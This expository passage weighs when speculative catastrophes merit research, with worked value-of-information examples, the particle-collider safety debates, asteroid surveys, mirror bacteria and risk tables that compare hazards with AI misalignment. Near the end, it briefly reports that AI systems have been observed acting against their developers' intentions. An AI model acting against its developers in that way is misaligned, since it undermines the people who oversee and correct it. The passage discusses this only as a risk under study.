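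Grey goo also meets all three criteria for a serious possibility, since it would be new, could spread without limit and would disrupt ecosystems. By comparison, nanodevices that carry drugs around the body might prove toxic after years of use. They are new too, and the body is a complex system, but the harm would be limited to patients.

Finally, officials imagine looking back on each choice. They should judge it by what they knew when they made it, so a bad outcome alone does not make it wrong.

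| Choice | If grey goo turns out to be impossible | If it turns out to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban nanotechnology | Patients went without new treatments for no reason | The ban may have prevented a disaster, or only moved the research elsewhere |
| Pay for a study | The government wasted a small sum | The government had an early warning |
| Do nothing | The government saved a small sum | Officials ignored a warning they could have checked cheaply |

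The study is the easiest choice to defend, but so is almost any cheap study of a terrible possibility. The last step therefore rules out few studies, and most of the screening has to happen in the second and third steps. These steps remove the nano divide, but they don't rank the fears that remain. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, considers symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, and suggests that they may be most useful as a starting point for more detailed arguments.

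### Possible, impossible or unknown

Betz, a philosopher, also separates two claims that people often confuse when they call an event possible. The stronger claim is that the event is consistent with everything scientists know, and the weaker is only that nobody has shown it to be inconsistent. He says that scientists "verify" a possibility when they establish the stronger claim, which does not require showing that the event will happen. They "falsify" a possibility when they show that existing knowledge rules it out.

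Sea level is a good example:

| Rise by 2100 | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Half a metre | Verified | It fits what scientists know about warming oceans and melting ice |
| 2 metres | Neither | Scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough to confirm it or rule it out |
| 100 metres | Falsified | Melting all the ice on Earth would add only about 70 metres |

A reasonable compromise between requiring verification and accepting everything that nobody has falsified is to study an unverified possibility if its supporters can say what evidence would count against it. For the 2-metre rise, measurements of ice sheets could provide that evidence. If funders required verification, they would refuse to study the rise, although it would flood many coastal cities. Accepting everything unfalsified would oblige them to study the radio signal that might provoke an unknown force, since nobody can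 refute a claim about a force with no stated properties.

Betz warns that a computer model of a complex system such as the climate may not be good enough to show that an outcome is possible. If the model leaves out an important process, its results may conflict with something scientists already know.

### Requiring a precedent

A simpler rule requires that something similar has happened before. This works well for influenza. After the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, governments had good reason to prepare for another, even if scientists could not predict when it would come. But a precedent can cause a false alarm, as in 1976, when American officials gave too much weight to the new swine flu's resemblance to the virus of 1918.

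A rule that requires a precedent would have missed the damage to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Companies had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators since the 1930s and later in spray cans, and valued them for being stable and nontoxic. When the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, no industrial chemical was known to have done so. Anyone who waited for a precedent would have lost the 11 years until 1985, when British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s.

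People can also disagree about what counts as similar. Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out sunlight. It has never happened, but in 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora put enough material into the upper atmosphere to cool the world and ruin harvests in Europe and North America the next year. Tambora is a precedent for nuclear winter only if a volcanic eruption is similar enough to burning cities, and a funder who already takes nuclear winter seriously will probably decide that it is.

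### Requiring a mechanism

Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone loss would have satisfied a rule that requires a described mechanism. They explained that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Other scientists could test each step separately, long before anybody saw a hole in the ozone layer.

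Even so, the mechanism was incomplete. Scientists had expected a gradual loss of ozone and did not foresee the hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surface of ice clouds. A funder should therefore treat a described mechanism as a reason to look for harm, without assuming the harm will take the form described.

A strict version of the rule would have excluded AIDS at first. In June 1981 American doctors reported that five young men in Los Angeles had a rare kind of pneumonia, but scientists did not identify the virus responsible until 1983. More than 40 million people have since died of AIDS. The early evidence was a pattern of unexplained illness, as it often is with a new disease. A rule that requires a mechanism therefore needs an exception for harm that has already begun.

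The rule can also produce false alarms, because people can describe a mechanism in detail without having any evidence that it is real. One example concerns strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks, a type of particle absent from ordinary matter. Some people feared that a particle collider might create a strangelet that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for this:

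- Large amounts of strange matter are stable.
- Small lumps last long enough to grow.
- The lumps have a negative charge, so that they attract atomic nuclei.
- A collision can produce one.

Jaffe and colleagues considered each of the four conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe either of the last two. If the conditions were independent and each had a 1-in-10 chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. Extra steps often make a story more convincing, but every uncertain step lowers its probability.

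### Requiring experts to agree

Expert agreement was a good guide at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. In 1991 Philippine and American scientists concluded that the volcano was likely to erupt violently, and the authorities moved tens of thousands of people away before it did. The scientists had some basis for their confidence because they had studied similar warning signs at other volcanoes.

The same rule would have excluded nuclear winter. In 1983, a group of American scientists predicted that a nuclear war could cause temperatures far below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Others calculated a much milder cooling a few years later, and scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Requiring them to agree first would have blocked research into the question they disagreed about.

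Sometimes the experts who are right lack authority. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Decision-makers often have only rough probabilities from experts, which are usually open to dispute.

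Experts may agree to dismiss a hypothesis without thinking it extremely improbable. The physicist Adrian Kent observes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that scientists often decline to pursue an idea with at best a 1% chance of being correct. This is sensible in everyday research, where most such ideas would waste their time, but a 1% chance of being wrong about the destruction of the Earth would be alarming. A funder should therefore ask experts both whether they believe the claim and how confident they are.

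### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn their warning about flawed arguments into a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is

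(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Some serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Error rates may be lower in physics, but physicists also make mistakes, and Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds:

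- **Theory:** In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which scientists had yet to discover. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.
- **Model:** In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
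- **Calculation:** In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If an argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of each of three kinds of error, the chance of at least one is about 3 in 1,000. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A study of strangelets took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give about a 3-in-1,000 chance of at least one error.

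The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Only this number changes in the table. The report's figure stays at one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
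| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord presented the argument at a conference, where Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure could apply to everything. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord replied that his analysis should apply only to experiments that might destroy humanity. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since people can claim that almost anything might destroy humanity. Ord and colleagues give a better reply in their paper, where they argue that a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so the risks of dropping it and of holding it cancel out.

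The table supports this reply. If a proof that pencils are safe contained a mistake, we would still have no reason to fear pencils, and the overall probability would hardly change. People can therefore use the formula only after judging how strong the case for the hazard was before they saw the safety argument. The formula gives them good reason to distrust a very low estimate, but not a reliable higher estimate to replace it.

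A second argument can help a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, this possibility adds only one in a billion to the total risk. But arguments can fail together if they rely on the same theory or come from people who share the same assumptions.

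### How physicists answered the collider fears

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and the fear that one might destroy the Earth is an unusually well-documented example of a speculative catastrophe that research dismissed. Physicists had faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they refuted the idea fairly definitively.

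The collider fears became public in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York was about to start. Jaffe and colleagues examined whether the machine might cause a disaster by producing a black hole, producing a strangelet, or disturbing empty space itself. Some physicists had speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a transition that would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

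Much of the reassurance came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. If such a collision could destabilise empty space, it would almost certainly have done so already. For strangelets, the best evidence came from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. It has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron on its surface.

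The comparison required some assumptions, because RHIC would collide gold instead of iron and any strangelets might move at different speeds. Critics could always invent properties that would make strangelets harmless on the Moon but deadly at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues replied that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". This is a fair point about every speculative hazard, because a researcher can rule out a stated mechanism but not every mechanism someone might invent later.

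Kent found a more serious problem in how the physicists described their results. In the first version of their review, they wrote that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such comments after he criticised them. The true risk could have been far smaller, but the limit was much too high to be reassuring by itself.

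In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap in the safety case. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues observe that the original safety case was flawed even though its conclusion held up.

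The case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a much more powerful machine at CERN, changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives the sequence:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two groups showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions |
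| 2003 | A CERN report relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted process that would make tiny black holes evaporate |
| 2004 | A leading expert questioned that process, which nobody had observed |
| 2008 | Two physicists published a safety case that did not depend on it |

Johnson, a law professor, thinks the pattern could suggest that CERN was looking for arguments to support a conclusion it had already reached. The physicists may instead have responded to criticism with better evidence, as researchers should. The 2008 argument favours this explanation, because in it the physicists start by conceding the critics' main point.

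Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that black holes would not evaporate. They also dealt with a weakness in the cosmic-ray comparison. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Their answer depended on the kind of black hole:

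- If it had an electric charge, the Earth or the Sun would stop it. Both have survived, so such black holes are either harmless or do not exist.
- If it was neutral and grew slowly, the Earth would reach the end of its natural life before the black hole did any noticeable damage.
- If it was neutral and grew quickly, cosmic rays would also have created such black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have destroyed them long ago. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

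Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used this work in CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth and about a billion on the Sun. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the assessment and added that the white dwarf argument would need further work before it was applied to colliders with much higher energies.

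Critics had already filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the LHC when CERN published its assessment, Physics World reported. Some physicists answered the public by joking that quantum mechanics gives everything a tiny chance of happening, so the machine might also produce dragons. Johnson rightly calls this a straw man, because the same could be said of any activity, including smoking. In Hansson's terms, the dragon scenario fails the test of alternative causes, while the black hole scenario passes because a published theory gave a specific reason why the LHC might produce a black hole.

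Johnson also questions whether the assessors were independent. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's assessment worked in its theory division, and its lead author later called the result of such reviews a "foregone conclusion". According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists go there for research, so few people with the necessary expertise have no connection to the laboratory. Kent recommends involving experts with no stake in the experiment and appointing a devil's advocate. Both would have cost little compared with the collider. Still, the conflict of interest matters less here than in most disputes, because astronomers who do not work for CERN can check the ages of white dwarfs.

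*World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the LHC shut down in June 2026 after nearly 18 years and that an upgraded version should start in 2030. The LHC's safe operation is weaker evidence than the survival of white dwarfs. Johnson notes that in one of Giddings and Mangano's scenarios, a stable black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so 18 years without incident could not rule it out. The upgraded collider may produce up to ten times as many collisions at a time, but even ten times as many collisions as in the original programme would be a tiny fraction of the number cosmic rays have already caused.

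Physicists could firmly dismiss fears that particle colliders would cause a catastrophe because similar collisions had been happening throughout the universe for billions of years. Researchers have no such record for most new technologies, including advanced AI, so a study of their risks may reduce the uncertainty without settling whether they would cause a catastrophe.

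## When a possible catastrophe is worth investigating

The physicists who examined the collider fears expected to find no danger and found none. The work was still worth doing because a different answer could have stopped the colliders. A study is useful when its result could change a decision. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a study instead of before it. Funders can use it to choose research topics before anyone knows which hazards are real.

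*A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026), a paper on choosing medical studies, defines three measures of the value of information. The expected value of perfect information is the most that any research could be worth. An analyst calculates how well people would do on average if they always learned the truth before choosing, then subtracts how well they can expect to do by choosing now. The expected value of partial perfect information is the same calculation for one unknown, such as how well a treatment works. The expected value of sample information measures the worth of a particular study, allowing for the chance that it gives the wrong answer, so a funder needs this measure to judge a proposal.

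All three are zero if no result would change the decision. If a council will build a flood wall no matter what its engineers find, it gains nothing by paying for their report.

### A worked example

Suppose a newly proposed hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real and would cost $10 trillion if it is. A $100 billion remedy would prevent 40% of that loss, or $4 trillion. A $20 million study would have a 50% chance of detecting the hazard if it is real, and we assume for now that the study never produces a false positive.

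1. If the government buys the remedy at once, it can expect to save 1/1,000 × $4 trillion = $4 billion, far less than the $100 billion cost. Acting at once makes sense only if the probability is above $100 billion ÷ $4 trillion = 2.5%.
2. If the government waits for the study and the study detects the hazard, buying the remedy leaves it better off by $4 trillion − $100 billion = $3.9 trillion.
3. The chance of this is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2,000. The study is therefore worth $1.95 billion on average, almost 100 times its price.
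4. The study breaks even when the probability × 1/2 × $3.9 trillion = $20 million, which gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

The probability needed to justify the study is about 1/2,400 of that needed to justify the remedy, so a research screen can be much looser than a rule for costly action.

The example also shows that some questions are not worth studying on their own. Research into how well the remedy works would have no value at this stage, because even a remedy that removed the whole loss would save only $10 billion in expectation, a tenth of its cost. The government would not buy it whatever the researchers found.

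Real studies also raise false alarms. Suppose this one does so 1% of the time when the hazard is not real, and the government buys the remedy whenever the study reports a hazard.

1. The chance of a false alarm is 999/1,000 × 1/100, or just under 1%. The expected waste is that chance multiplied by $100 billion, which is $999 million.
2. The net gain from the study falls to $1,950 million − $999 million − $20 million = $931 million.
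3. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the study now breaks even when *p* × $1.95 trillion = (1 − *p*) × $1 billion + $20 million. This gives a probability of about 1 in 1,900.

| Price of the study | False alarms | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | about 1 in 97,500 |
| $200 million | None | about 1 in 9,750 |
| $20 million | 0.5% | about 1 in 3,750 |
| $20 million | 1% | about 1 in 1,900 |
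| Free | 1% | about 1 in 1,950 |

A study's errors can therefore matter much more than its price. Making the study free hardly changes the break-even point, while halving the false alarms nearly halves it. The funder would do better to pay ten times as much for a study that raised no false alarms.

The government could also refuse to act on a weak report. If the hazard starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, a positive report from the study with a 1% false-alarm rate raises this to about 4.8%. That is enough to justify the remedy, although about 19 out of 20 such reports would be wrong. If the initial chance is below about 1 in 1,950, even a positive report leaves it under 2.5%, which is too low to justify the remedy. The government should ignore the report in that case, so it should not pay for the study.

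### What the calculation leaves out

A study that only breaks even is no better than no study, and the same researchers could usually do something more useful. For example, NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that long-period comets, which take centuries or more to return, made up only about 1% of the risk from impacts and would be hard to catalogue. It recommended spending the limited money on asteroids and on comets that return more often.

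Each further study is also worth less. In the example without false alarms, a study that finds nothing lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. After six such results the probability is about 1 in 64,000, and a seventh study is still worth its price. After seven it is about 1 in 128,000, which is too low to justify an eighth, so the funder should stop after spending $140 million. This assumes that each study has a fresh chance of catching what the others missed, because seven studies that would all miss the same things are not much better than one.

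The example assumes that the remedy will still work after the study ends, which may be false for a technology that is spreading quickly. If no remedy exists, the calculation gives the study no value, though researchers sometimes find one while studying the problem.

The health paper's formulas also measure only the benefit of estimating the numbers in a model more precisely. A study that shows a model is flawed in the way Ord and colleagues describe could be worth far more than the formulas predict.

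Finally, some research creates danger. If the study with 1% false alarms had even a 1-in-11,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion loss, that would cancel its expected gain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this comparison for science in general, weighing its benefits against deaths from biological disasters that it might make possible. The benefits and harms balance if such disasters kill an average of 0.16% of humanity a year, equivalent to one that kills half of all people every 320 years. Estimates derived from a forecasting tournament were lower by a factor of about 77 for forecasters with strong records and about 4 for experts in the subject. The benefits of science as a whole therefore exceed the harms, although the harms offset about 28% of the benefits in the most pessimistic forecast. This average can't show that any particular experiment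 is safe, because most of the danger may come from a few experiments.

### Starting with a cheap look

A funder can avoid many wasted studies by screening in stages. One person might spend a week checking whether a claim contradicts known facts. If it doesn't, a few specialists could examine it for some months, and only the most serious claims would reach experiments or surveys that cost millions. The early stages should let doubtful claims through, because later stages can weed out false alarms but can't recover a real risk that was dropped.

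In the worked example, the government could respond to a positive report by paying for a second study before deciding whether to buy the remedy. Suppose the second study costs $500 million and confirms 90% of the real hazards reported by the first study and 1% of its false alarms. The government buys the remedy only if both studies report the hazard.

| Average result at a probability of 1 in 1,000 | One study | Two stages |
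|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting on a real hazard | $1,950 million | $1,755 million |
| Cost of the first study | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the second study | none | $5 million |
| Waste on unnecessary remedies | $999 million | $10 million |
| Net gain | $931 million | $1,720 million |
| Break-even probability | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 50,000 |

The $500 million study adds only about $5 million to the average cost because the government needs it in about one case in 100. But this second study must not repeat the first one's mistakes, so different people should do it, preferably with different methods.

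### The asteroid surveys

Asteroid research grew in roughly this way, though nobody planned the stages. In the 1980s Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, and other scientists began to study what large impacts would do. By the 1990s, research suggested that an object 1.5 to 2 kilometres wide could seriously harm civilisation wherever it struck, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. Experts set the search threshold at a more cautious 1 kilometre.

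In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometer wide by 2008. It budgeted only $4.1 million a year for the search from 2006 to 2012.

Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can work out whether it is on course to hit the Earth. If it isn't, they can stop counting it as a risk for the next century or so, and if it is, governments may have decades to deflect it. The remaining risk comes mostly from objects nobody has found.

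NASA's experts estimated that expected deaths from impacts with global effects averaged about 1,000 a year before the surveys and would fall to about 90 by 2008. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of about 320 to 3,100 and 3 to 700. Including smaller impacts brought the remaining total to about 300 "casualties" a year, but more than half of these represented property damage from tsunamis. The experts thought it realistic to count a tenth of the tsunami figure as deaths, which gives a total of about 155. GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, puts the 2003 estimate at roughly 150 deaths a year and reports that a 2010 update lowered it to 91.

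By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

The next stage went less smoothly. The 2003 experts recommended finding 90% of the hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million. Congress set a similar goal in 2005, with a 2020 deadline, but the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that the government provided no new money for it over the next five years. Astronomers had found only about 45% of these objects by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA now spends $41 million a year finding and studying near-Earth objects. It is also building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which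 should cost $1.6 billion and launch by June 2028.

The cost of each reduction in risk has risen steeply. At $4.1 million a year, ten years of the first search would cost about $41 million, and it removed roughly 900 expected deaths a year. The 2003 plan for smaller objects would have removed about 270 casualties a year, many of them property damage converted into casualties, for at least $236 million. NEO Surveyor costs several times more, but it could still be worthwhile. At $2 million per life, removing all 91 expected deaths a year would be worth about $180 million a year, so the benefits could match the telescope's cost in roughly a decade. The true benefit is probably smaller, because astronomers have found many more asteroids since 2010. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that large undiscovered objects are increasingly rare.

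There is no agreed way to decide when to stop spending. The committee for the National Academies' 2010 study had to recommend an "optimal" approach to completing the survey, but *Optimal Approaches*, a chapter of that study, concludes that nobody could define "optimal" in a way that everyone would accept.

Screening continues after an object is discovered. If an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, NASA must notify the rest of the government. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, with a possible impact in December 2032, but further observations in February reduced the chance to almost nothing. The false alarm used few resources because a 1% chance triggered messages and more telescope time rather than a deflection mission.

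### Mirror bacteria

Research on mirror bacteria could increase the danger they pose, whereas astronomers can study an asteroid without making it more dangerous. Mirror bacteria do not exist, but they might be disastrous if they did. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms, like left and right hands, but life normally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

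Some scientists once wanted to create mirror bacteria, partly because the bacteria could produce mirror-image drugs in large quantities. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The first screening took place mostly through conversation. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists discussed the idea with scientists in other fields. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food with the right handedness, but some bacteria live on light and simple chemicals that have no handedness, and mirror versions might too. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports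 that several researchers who had worked towards mirror life decided against it.

In December 2024 an international group that included some of these researchers published a warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the group feared that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. It recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria given current knowledge, and that scientists study the danger without moving closer to making them. It wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

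Refraining from making mirror bacteria would sacrifice unusually little. Nobody can make them with current technology, and the group thought their benefits would be limited compared with those of mirror molecules. If giving them up meant losing $1 billion in benefits but prevented a possible $10 trillion loss, it would be worthwhile at any probability of that loss above 1 in 10,000. When a precaution sacrifices so little, we may not need a more precise estimate of the probability before adopting it.

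Since the warning, the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have held meetings on the subject. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. People who wrote the warning organise meetings through this fund, so they have helped to arrange the review of their own warning. This raises the same doubt about independence as CERN's review of its own collider.

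The authors believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and argues that secrecy would be impractical and destabilising. The danger was still unproven in July 2026, when *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) called mirror life hypothetical and attributed the warning to "some scientists".

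Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but the most direct test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one. They may therefore never be able to dismiss this danger as firmly as physicists dismissed the collider fears.

### Why worry collects around hazards that resist analysis

Garfinkel (2022) argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that people will predictably worry most about hazards that are hard to analyse. Someone who first hears about a plausible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being a major risk. If research could settle the question, it would have a 90% chance of ending the worry. Over time, worry therefore fades for most hazards that researchers can analyse and remains for those they cannot.

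Suppose ten hazards each have an independent 10% chance of being a major risk, and research can settle only five of them. There is a 59% chance that none of those five is a major risk. If so, the other five will top the list simply because nobody could examine them properly.

Garfinkel contrasts climate change, for which scientists have tested models and precise measurements, with AI misalignment. When he wrote, people assessing AI relied heavily on abstract arguments, loose analogies and experiments on systems very different from future ones. He does not think it irrational to worry more about AI because of this uncertainty. He imagines two slot machines, each initially with a 10% chance of being a type that always pays. The manufacturer identifies the first from its model number and says that it almost certainly never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance of paying is still 10%,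 which makes it the better bet even though it probably never pays either.

One reply to *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* is that 10% is too high a starting probability. If 99 out of 100 alarming ideas turn out to have at most a 1% chance of disaster, and the other is certain to be disastrous, the average is at most about 2%. Garfinkel answers that he meant only the most plausible threats, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. The starting probability matters a great deal because weak evidence cannot move people far from it.

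Another reply is that hazards are like slot machines with unknown payouts, where a good strategy is to try the machines that might pay the most. Garfinkel objects that pulling a lever both tests the machine and collects the prize, whereas studying a hazard and reducing it are usually separate. This matters to funders because the hazard that worries people most may not be the one where more research would help most.

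The table compares four made-up proposals, each for a $20 million study with no false alarms. For the first three, acting on a discovery would save $3.9 trillion after paying for the remedy.

| Hazard | Chance that it is real | Chance that the study detects it if real | Expected gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to analyse | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about $98 |
| Hard to analyse | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about $4 |
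| Easy but unlikely | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | about $2 |
| Likely but with no remedy | 1 in 100 | 50% | $0 |

A funder should start with the hazard that is easy to analyse. After five clean results, another study of it would return only about $3 per dollar, and the hazard that is hard to analyse would be the better choice. The funder should also adjust these figures for how many people already work on each hazard, how soon the answer would arrive and whether the research is dangerous.

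The hard hazard shows why funders should not keep paying for research until everyone stops worrying. One clean result lowers its probability only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,020. If the funder continued for as long as each study was worth its price, it would spend $1.36 billion on 68 clean studies, compared with only seven studies for the easy hazard, and the hard hazard's probability would still be about 1 in 4,000.

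Before each stage, a funder should therefore write down which results would justify the next stage and which would end the research. If several studies barely change the estimate, more studies of the same kind will probably not help, and the money should go to a better method, a cheap precaution or another hazard. Raising the hard hazard's detection rate from 2% to 10% would make each later study five times as valuable.

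Researchers can keep monitoring a hazard after they stop studying it in depth. The National Research Council recommends that astronomers continue searching even after they meet the target, because collisions can change asteroids' orbits and new objects arrive from farther away. Such monitoring can cost much less than the original search. For mirror bacteria, researchers could watch for progress on the technologies needed to make them, and reopen the question if a laboratory gets close.

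## What is known about AI misalignment and about hazards already accepted

A fair comparison of AI misalignment with accepted hazards has to cover how likely each one is, how much harm the estimate refers to, and what the estimate is based on. Craters and ash layers provide usable estimates of how often asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur. Estimates for nuclear war rest on little more than informed opinion, and those for AI misalignment are no better founded, although researchers have observed AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

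### Probabilities for the accepted hazards

In 2022 the US Congress ordered a study of the catastrophic risks of the next 30 years. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI and all the accepted hazards except reactor accidents. It gives frequencies for asteroids and eruptions but none for AI, whose likelihood it calls "deeply uncertain". *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) quotes an annual estimate for pandemics.

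Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is roughly one per 10,000 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors running, the chance of such an accident somewhere in the world is about 4% a year.

| Hazard | Severity | Probability | Chance per century at that rate | What the figure rests on |
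|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Object about 3 km wide, global devastation | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 100,000 | Observed frequency: craters and telescope counts |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Largest class of eruption | 1 in 15,000 per year | about 1 in 150 | Observed frequency: geological record |
| Severe pandemic | Kills 0.1% of humanity, about 8 million people | 1.6% per year | about 80% | Past pandemics and statistical modelling |
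| Nuclear war | Any nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | the same | Expert judgment |
| Extreme climate change | Warming above 4°C | Below 1%, with no end date given | unknown | Physical models and a judgment about emissions |
| Major reactor accident | Release on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima | about 4% per year | about 99% | Observed frequency, from two accidents |

The hazards differ too much in severity to be ranked by the fourth column. Covid-19 is a borderline case for the pandemic row. By January 2022 it had officially killed 5.5 million people, which is below the threshold, but an estimate that included unrecorded deaths was 12.7 million. Covid-19 did not threaten civilisation, so a pandemic that does must be less likely than 1.6% a year, though Baum says the probability is hard to quantify. Humanity has also survived at least four eruptions of roughly the size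 in the table during the past 100,000 years.

Two of the other figures are less certain than they look. The reactor figure is based on only two accidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 16% a year, and newer reactors may be safer than the record suggests. The climate figure depends on what people do as well as physics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected about 4.4°C of warming by late this century on its highest emissions path, so putting the chance below 1% means assuming that the world will avoid that path.

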